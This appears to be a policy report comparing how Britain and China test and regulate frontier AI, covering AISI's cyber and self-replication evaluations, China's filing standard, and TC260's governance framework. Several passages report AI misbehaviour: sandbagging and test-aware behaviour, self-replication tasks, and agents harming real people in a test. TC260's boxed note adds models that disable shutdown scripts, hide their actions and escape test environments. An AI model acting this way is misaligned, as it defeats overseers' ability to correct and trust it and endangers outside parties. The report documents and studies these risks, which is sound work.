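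As in the later test of Kimi K3, the network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks, and later reached nearly the same conclusion about Kimi K3. About three months after one closed model showed this skill in April, anyone could download a model that had it.

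Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures partly support them. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the sceptics are right that Mythos was not unique, then two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other, which is hardly reassuring.

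*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the AI Security Institute in May 2026, estimates how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks they carry out on their own. For each task, the institute estimates how long a human expert would need, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

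The exact doubling time is doubtful for several reasons. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and guessed the times for the rest. Just six tasks last eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the strongest models. AISI also caps how much text a model may process per task, which keeps scores comparable over the years but understates what a well-funded attacker could do. The direction of the trend is clear, though. Dropping any single model from the data from before Mythos Preview keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR, an American non-profit that tests models, gets 4.2 months for ordinary software work.

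### Loss of control

The 2023 paper's distinction between capability and disposition helps explain AISI's work on loss of control. On the capability side, the institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of what a model would need to do to copy itself across the internet: obtain its own weights, rent computers, install itself on them and stay there. On the 11 tests that AISI tracks over time, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and badly at installing themselves and persisting. The tasks are also simpler than they would be in reality, and a model trying to escape would have to complete all of them in a row without anybody noticing.

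Among models' dispositions, AISI looks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. When told to, models can do this subtly enough to fool automated monitors. To find out whether they do it unprompted, AISI ran a monitor over 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming, but in a few transcripts the model noticed it was being tested and changed its behaviour. The monitor read only what models wrote down as they worked, so it would have missed any unwritten intentions. AISI also found that its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a harder task. Through the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, AISI also funds outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

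In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people outside the test, which made the question of disposition less hypothetical. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and could resume most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed Burnham on the growing risks at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Their central judgement, quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that AI companies'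 use of AI to build the next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer in recent months, and that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee and made human control the core principle of his AI policy (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to adopt this principle next year in a "Manchester Compact".

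The British government therefore gives loss of control a much higher priority than the US government, whose only designated test is for hacking. Britain has paid for tests of self-replication since AISI's early days, and its prime minister now puts loss of control ahead of the other dangers. The latest budget adds £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but Burnham's office doesn't say how much goes to each. Judging by what AISI has published this year, its testers still spend much of their effort on hacking, as the Americans do.

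### What the word "security" left out

The renaming drew two objections. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", and other experts saw a shift from safety to national security, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. They feared that the government would neglect harms to ordinary people. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, read AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain meant to use frontier AI in defence and intelligence, and argued that the models' security flaws made such use a danger to the country.

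Ministers replied that nothing important had changed. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, saying much the same. Kyle added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, independent checks that AI systems do what their makers promise.

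The claim of continuity is about half right. The institute's early work did centre on weapons, hacking and control, but its social research, which is not about national security in any ordinary sense, carried on after the change. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters in which 32 percent of those who used chatbots had consulted one about the 2024 election in the week before it. In a randomised experiment, people who looked up political questions with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. In another survey, of 2,028 people, a third had turned to AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

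The government did drop bias, however, and its reason for doing so is weaker than its reason for keeping the rest. The 2023 paper called discrimination by a model a kind of alignment problem, because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. An institute that studies alignment would therefore have good grounds to study discrimination too. The alternatives Kyle named fund fixes for bias and encourage careful adoption of AI, but as he described them, neither tests the most capable models for bias before release. British equality law binds employers and service providers, so it could apply to a hospital that treated patients unequally because of an AI system, but it would do little about the developer who supplied the model.

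Other harms are crowding out bias in 2026, as Birtwistle worried, but those harms are real. Burnham told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Crime against individuals may have suffered most from the competition for attention, at least in public. Kyle promoted it in 2025 as the new part of the remit, but none of the charts in that year's report cover it.

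### The government's other list

Britain also has a general list of dangers, the National Risk Register, which the Cabinet Office publishes. It describes a reasonable worst case for emergencies such as a pandemic, a flood or a terrorist attack, and scores the likelihood and impact of each. In the terms used earlier, it is a list of risks, while AISI's list covers only hazards.

The 2023 register scores emergencies such as a cyberattack on the health and social care system or a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, whoever carries them out and with whatever tools. It lists AI itself, without a score, among the "chronic" risks, slow problems that weaken the country over time, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The register covers the cyberattack as an event, while AISI measures one of the things that could make it more likely. AISI's results do not show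 by how much. Loss of control is not among the scored emergencies, and it would be hard to score because there is no record of past cases from which to estimate how often it happens.

### Testing by consent

All of this testing depends on the companies' agreement. AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, and giving it that power would take an act of Parliament (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

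This arrangement proved vulnerable to a foreign government's request in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to be sure the systems were secure before partners received them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration dropped the request in October, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request had halted the most important part of Britain's programme for 17 days.

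A law could fix part of this. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not yet introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in December. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to mandate requirements either, and describes its role as helping developers agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards.

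The argument for a bill requiring access to models is that voluntary cooperation fails when a company or its home government has a reason to hide something. But most of the developers are American. If British law demanded a model that Washington wanted withheld, a company might delay its release in Britain, and AISI could lose the informal cooperation that lets it find flaws early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access by having it support a domestic industry of model testers and research ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. That would give AISI other useful work, but not access to a reluctant developer's unreleased models.

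The legal duties likely to arrive soonest would fall on the organisations that attackers target. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass, would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, with tougher fines. A hospital hit by ransomware would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours. As Burnham's office describes it, the bill would place no duties on the company whose AI model the attackers used.

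## What must AI services in China be tested for?

In China, a company must assess a chatbot before offering it to the general public, and file it with the CAC, the internet regulator. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, set this requirement. Developers can decline to give their models to American or British testers.

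The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that builds a powerful model and keeps it in-house. Filing is compulsory for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. A chatbot open to everybody could easily fit it. Filing therefore depends on a service's possible influence on the public, whereas the American order of 2026 selects models by their ability to hack.

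The Measures also hold providers responsible for what their models generate, as if the providers had produced it themselves. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. The Measures set no fines of their own and refer most breaches to existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and in serious cases suspend the service. Suspension could cost a company more than a fine if its main product is a chatbot.

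By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the latest notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had registered with the CAC's local offices, a separate procedure for apps that use a model somebody else has already filed. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

### The 31 risks

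The Measures require an assessment but give no method for it. The standards committee TC260 supplied one in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, and told companies to submit their assessment report when they filed. A longer version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but companies have good reason to follow it because its stated purpose is to support filing, testing and evaluation.

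Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The last column of the table gives the resulting minimum for each group.

| Group | Risks | What falls in it | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert the state or overthrow socialism; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism or undermining social stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits | 400 |
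| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and other kinds | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, breaches of business ethics, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition, and others | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, misuse of a person's likeness, damage to reputation or honour, breaches of privacy and of personal data rights, and others | 140 |
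| Failure in demanding services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine, counselling, finance and critical infrastructure | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole set must have at least 2,000, so each company decides how to distribute the other 870.

The risks in the first group are more varied than its name suggests. Three of the eight are plainly political: subversion, harm to the nation's security or image, and separatism. Terrorist propaganda and incitement to ethnic hatred are illegal in many democracies too. "False and harmful information" could mean a fake cancer cure or an accurate report that embarrasses an official, depending on who decides what is false.

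All 31 risks concern what a service produces or the data that went into it. If the gang from the hospital case asked a Chinese chatbot for ransomware, the request would probably come under "other content prohibited by laws", and the test would check whether the model wrote the code. The standard includes no test of whether an agent built on the model could break into the hospital by itself. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no questions or pass mark to this advice. The 2025 standard omits the advice.

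### How the assessment works

The assessment begins with the training data and ends with the model's answers:

1. **Data sources.** Before collecting data from a website, supplier or open dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit.
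2. **Training data.** The company filters all the data and then checks what is left. People examine at least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and 96 percent must be clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the total, and there the pass mark is 98 percent.
3. **Keywords.** The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which help to filter data and check answers, and updates it at least once a week. Each risk in the "core values" group needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination at least 100.
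4. **Answers.** From its bank of 2,000 or more questions, the company draws at least 1,000 for people to mark and 1,000 for software to mark. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
5. **Refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not, and tests at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.

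The pass mark is 90 percent, which allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. Users should see fewer than that, because the mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, and providers must also screen what users type and suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material.

A more serious weakness is that companies write their own questions, so a company with an easy set will score well, and two companies' scores can't be compared. Under the 2024 document, a provider could do the whole assessment itself if three people in positions of responsibility signed the report. It could also report that it failed a requirement, as long as it explained why and described how it would comply. The 2025 standard is stricter on paper, because an item generally passes only if the company obtains every expected result. However, the list of risks and the pass marks for refusals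 are in appendices labelled "for reference", while the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent mark for answers are in the main text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

### Three questions about one parliament

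The standard describes types of question but gives no examples, so the examples here are invented. They all concern the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

AI services in China must be tested on questions they should not refuse, such as "How does someone become a deputy to the National People's Congress?" These questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 such questions, so a company that made its chatbot avoid every mention of the legislature would soon fail.

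An example of a sensitive request is "Write a leaflet urging people to overthrow the National People's Congress and the socialist system." Such a leaflet would be incitement to subvert state power, the first risk on the list. To pass, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 requests of this type.

Most political questions are somewhere in between, such as "Why do critics call the National People's Congress a rubber stamp?" The standard requires refusal only when a question is obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, so the model should answer this one. But the answer must not harm the national image, and the company is supposed to bring its model's answers closer to "mainstream perception". A fair summary of the critics' arguments might fail. The safest answer repeats the official account. A cautious company could instead put the question in the set its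 model should refuse, since it writes both that set and the set its model should answer.

The standard therefore affects what models say as well as what they refuse to discuss, which may help explain the official narratives that CAISI found in DeepSeek's answers. The gap between Kimi K2 Thinking's Chinese and English answers could narrow, because the 2025 standard, unlike the 2024 document, requires test questions in every language a service supports. But the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer has less reason to censor the answers that foreigners get from a downloaded copy of a model.

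### Labels on AI-generated material

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their systems generate. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) call for two kinds of label. Explicit labels are noticeable to people, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. Implicit labels are data in the file that identify the provider and give the item a reference number. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, accompanies the rules, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

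Platforms must check the files they carry for these labels. If a file contains an implicit label, the platform tells viewers that AI generated it. If there is no label but the person who posted the file declares it AI-generated, the platform says that it might be. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it marks the file as suspected AI content. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but they must then accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep records for at least six months. Companies also submit their labelling materials when they file, so labelling is part of the check before release.

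In Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, says the labelling rules are meant to limit the spread of false and harmful information and make content traceable. A label can warn someone that a video of a relative asking for money is fake. Records that trace a file to its maker help the police catch the fraudster, but they could also help them find the author of a satirical video.

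### Companions and agents

The rules of 2026 cover more than content. In April the CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on "human-like interaction services", which imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional contact. The measures took effect on 15 July. According to a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't offer this kind of contact.

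Providers of human-like AI services may not foster emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or manipulate users into decisions against their own interests. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. When a user shows signs of addiction, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users must be able to leave easily, and the character may not try to keep them talking.

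These services need a safety assessment before they launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider spots users in crisis and protects children and the elderly. The highest fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

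董 and 汪 (2026) object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, published in a Chinese social science journal, that the measures identify vulnerable people by a single standard. They propose taking users' mental condition into account. According to Latham & Watkins, the special protections depend on age. A lonely or depressed 40-year-old gets the crisis provisions and the two-hour reminders but none of the extra safeguards for children or the elderly.

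In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines to both regulate and promote AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The guidelines, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism, make safety a "bottom-line" requirement and call for tools that can detect and block an agent's misbehaviour. They also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

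In November the industry ministry added checks on how AI agents work with the devices they run on. Phones, tablets and wearable devices with an agent already installed must now undergo these checks before they can get a network access licence. The ministry also requires an assessment of the risk of fraud and an advance test of the device's ability to prevent it, according to *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Each agent should have a unique identity code, and manufacturers have to report major changes and repeat the network tests. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) adds that the notice covers an agent's permissions, data security and the way it carries out tasks, and that updates to devices already in use need an expert assessment. The fraud requirements make sense because swindlers could easily use an agent that can open a banking app and send money.

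### Political control or protection of users?

Control over politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules, according to Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they write that privacy, discrimination and the effects on jobs have played a supplementary role. They were discussing an official but non-binding framework that lists nearly thirty risks, and they thought the emphasis on content was unlikely to change.

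The filing rule is strong evidence for their view. A service has to file if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people, not because it handles medical records or has many young users. The standard lists the "core values" group first and requires twice as many keywords for each of its risks as for each discrimination risk. It requires none for the other three groups. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise conclude that the Interim Measures address several risks but particularly "information content safety and security".

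But the same texts also contain many rules that political control doesn't explain. The Interim Measures require providers to prevent minors from becoming addicted to their services, ban the collection of unnecessary personal information, and give people a way to have their data corrected or deleted. The 2025 standard requires companies to let users opt out of training on what they type, in no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu. The minimum number of test questions is slightly higher for discrimination than for "core values".

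The rule on consent is the strictest because it allows no failures, whereas up to one in ten of a model's answers can break the rules on content. If a company's training data include personal information, its assessors sample at least 1,000 of those items or a tenth of them, and every item sampled must have the person's consent or another legal basis. But companies can get consent records entirely right more easily than a model's behaviour, and the exception for other legal grounds could be wide.

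The 2026 rules are harder to reconcile with Sheehan and Singer's October 2025 account. The list of banned content for companion chatbots still includes subversion, separatism and "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past, but the new provisions concern dependence, manipulation and children. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao contrasts them with earlier regulation, which focused on content, algorithms and data, and sums up their principle as AI that should help people and not "harm, deceive or exploit them". The ban on virtual partners could be partly motivated by a fear that lonely citizens with virtual spouses threaten social order. A 2024 official framework, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, raised the concern that AI could change traditional views on fertility. But that would not explain the fraud tests on phones, which come from a different ministry.

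On balance, Sheehan and Singer are right about how the system started and what still triggers the main filing duty. But their account is too narrow for the 2026 rules, which require AI companions and phones to pass separate checks for other harms. "Social stability" is therefore an incomplete summary of what China regulates, even if political content is still at the top of the list.

The rules mostly protect users from companies, not from the authorities. The Interim Measures require providers to keep users' conversations confidential, but providers must also keep records on users who engage in illegal activities and report them to the authorities. Someone who asks a chatbot to help organise a banned protest could therefore be reported to the police.

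Evidence from enforcement, such as the reasons the CAC turns services down, would be better, but the CAC's public notices count only the services that completed the procedure. Sheehan and Singer's case would be much weaker if most refusals were over weak protection of children or personal data. If most were over answers about politics, the user protections would look more like additions to a system of censorship.

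## How much does China worry about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control?

The checks a Chinese chatbot must pass deal with what the model produces. TC260 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, so it is weaker evidence of priorities than the filing rules, but it shows what the regulator's own experts worry about and how fast their worries are changing.

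### Three versions in two years

The CAC, the regulator, guides the drafting of the framework, and TC260 worked on the latest version with the CAC's data and technology support centre, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, and other institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer note that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the previous version.

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework, dated 9 September 2024, divided dangers into those inherent in the technology and those that come from people using or abusing it. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) points out that TC260 already included AI that becomes autonomous and tries to seize control from humans. The idea was therefore present in China before the agents of 2026. But it was one item in a long list, and the Interim Measures then in force did not deal with it.

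Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, added a third group, "derivative" risks, for wider effects such as lost jobs and ethical problems. It also went much further on weapons. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" refers to the spread of dangerous knowledge, not to a model escaping its operators, so searching the text for the phrase would mix up two dangers.

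The drafters were thinking of extremists and terrorists, who might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. One of the drafters' remedies is to keep sensitive data about weapons out of a model's training. That would help keep the model from learning the material, but it is weakest against retrieval, because a model with a search tool can read documents it never saw in training.

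Two months later, on 27 November 2025, the central government published an arms control white paper that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) "increasingly prominent". This was apparently the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters did not mention AI. The newsletter suggests that China may have singled out chemicals to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety, which it had just co-hosted with the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.

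Version 2.0 also gave loss of control in the usual sense a more prominent place. It added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix that listed human control first among its principles. People should keep the final say at critical stages and be able to stop a system in extreme situations through "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writing on the CAC's website, called the change a "major leap", China Daily reported. Wang said the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

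In 2025, version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also added a way to grade risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a project that places a European standards expert in China, lists this as one of the two main changes, along with a finer classification of risks. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. Version 3.0 keeps all three factors and sets out the grading principles in its first appendix. Regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the scheme and match their safeguards to the grade.

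The three factors suit openly sold products. An AI system that sorts emergency patients in every hospital in a province would score high on use and scale, so health officials could demand more of it than of an app that recommends films. The ransomware gang's agent is harder to grade, because one gang is a small-scale user and won't report its activities to a regulator. Officials can use this kind of scheme to decide how closely to supervise a legitimate service, but it is a poor guide to which models would be most useful to criminals.

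### What version 3.0 says about agents and control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, opens by saying that over the past year AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, automated hacking had improved sharply, and dangers in cyberspace were spreading to the physical world. In the longer term, the preface says, people should stay alert to whether AI could develop at a speed and in a direction they can't foresee or control. It says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, through models that learn, optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. The directors of Britain's AISI gave Andy Burnham a similar warning in November.

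People near the top of the Chinese system had been discussing this concern for some time. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned later that year of loss of control through recursive self-improvement, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It is unknown whether Zheng influenced the drafters, but the preface raises the same danger in an official text.

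The framework sorts its risks into the three groups that version 2.0 established.

| Group | Where the danger comes from | Examples in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data, chips and software | Invented facts, bias, poisoned training data, a model that deceives its testers, interrupted chip supplies |
| Application | People misusing AI, or AI going wrong in use | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, cyberattacks carried out by agents |
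| Derivative | Effects on society, and AI beyond human reach | Damage to social structures, the environment, culture and ethics; AI that escapes human control |

Loss of control appears in all three groups. Under inherent risks, TC260 lists models that break rules to finish a task, acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note gives examples that it attributes to industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done. Others broke out of the test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but this last example resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

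The note cites only "industry reports" for its claim that models reason about underperforming. That claim needs more detail, because AISI found no such reasoning when it searched its own test transcripts. But the note draws the right conclusion for regulators. If a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, the test result is less reliable, which is a problem for China because its approach to AI depends so much on standards and assessments.

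TC260 also criticizes both open and closed models. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't fix every copy. The makers of closed models write their own safety rules, outsiders can hardly audit them, and the safeguards often can't judge the context of a request. Hugging Face ran into this last problem this summer, when leading American models declined to help it investigate the breach and it used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same article reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified the successor, GLM-5.3, once its weights were public, which fits TC260's complaint about open models.

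Agents take up more of version 3.0 than any other new subject. The classification has four kinds of agent risk: misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. An appendix on managing agents fills nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts an interview in which the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains the emphasis by saying that what agents do in virtual space now has tangible effects in the real world. Wen adds that the framework isn't mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

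The framework separates three cyberattack risks, which the hospital case can illustrate. A gang could use AI to mount an attack beyond its own skill by giving orders in plain language. The hospital's defences could fail because they rely on fixed rules and known attack patterns, while the attacking software adapts. Or an agent with a legitimate task could decide to break into the hospital's network to finish it. TC260 describes this agent as forming the intention to attack by itself, and says the result could be a large incident with no warning. It adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and escaped from test environments.

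This goes further than the American order of 2026 in one respect. TC260 asks separately whether a model might hack on its own initiative, while the NSA's benchmark measures whether a model can hack, whoever is directing it. But TC260 has only a paragraph on this, not a benchmark.

The framework's fifth governing principle is that AI should always remain under human control. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control. But the same chapter calls promoting innovation and development the "first task", and its first principle is to be "inclusive and prudent". Officials should use regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision, and leave room for mistakes. They should act promptly only on risks to the public's rights and interests, national security, or human survival and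 development.

TC260 includes supply chain disruption among the inherent risks, though it has nothing to do with how AI behaves. It accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies, export controls and other unilateral measures to block the global AI supply chain, threatening supplies of chips, software, tools and services. It doesn't name the United States, but the reference is clear. The item belongs on the list because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, including a developer's ability to buy chips. The complaint soon looked dated, because by late October 2026 China had new AI export controls of its own, which were the subject of an issue of AI Safety in China.

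### What Chinese testers measure

Chinese organisations spend time and computing power testing for these dangers, which is better evidence of their priorities than a written framework alone. The testers are mostly research institutes and a non-profit, though, and no company has to pass their tests.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its first large set of tests in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) uses a method the lab developed with Concordia AI. The method identifies where a model is deployed, where the threat comes from, and which capability makes the harm possible. For the hospital, these might be a network of old machines, a criminal gang, and skill at finding software flaws. This is close to a full threat model, and it would distinguish a gang using a model from a model acting alone.

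The laboratory assessed models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. It rated each model green, yellow or red in each area, in rising order of danger. No model was rated red. All were green for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, only some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were rated yellow.

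AISI's 2025 tests covered at least five of the seven areas that Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese laboratory, examined (hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception and self-replication), so the two were looking for much the same dangers. Four of the seven areas concern loss of control in some form. AISI's self-replication results that summer were more worrying than Shanghai AI Lab's, but the two aren't comparable. AISI reported how many tasks a model could complete, while Shanghai AI Lab reported whether a model crossed a threshold that the lab had set itself.

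Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas but leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It adds harder scenarios for cyber offence and tests whether one model can persuade another. It also studies "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes astray as it adds to its own memory and tools, and proposes ways to reduce the dangers it measures. The laboratory's newest results are therefore about hacking and control, though the omission of weapons doesn't mean that it has stopped caring about them.

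Other work from the laboratory suggests that such results go out of date quickly. Its researchers built PACEbench with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It is a set of hacking tests with several machines, uncertain targets and working defences. In 2025 they tested seven frontier models, which managed some simple tasks with a single flaw, did much worse on networks of several machines, and never got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. By July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 could complete an intrusion into a simulated company network, although that network, unlike PACEbench's, had no defences.

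Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise. Its *Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform* tracks models over time and gives them a "risk index" in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia reported that the highest index reached by any model had risen in a year by 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biology, 17 percent in chemistry and 50 percent in loss of control. The index is a score, so a 50 percent rise doesn't mean that an accident is 50 percent more likely.

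The GPT and Claude models were among the most capable, but their scores stayed low in all four areas, so the index seems to depend heavily on safeguards. Scores for the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined. A Chinese organisation rated American models as safer than Chinese ones, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, covered the platform. This suggests that Chinese work on AI safety is not only public relations.

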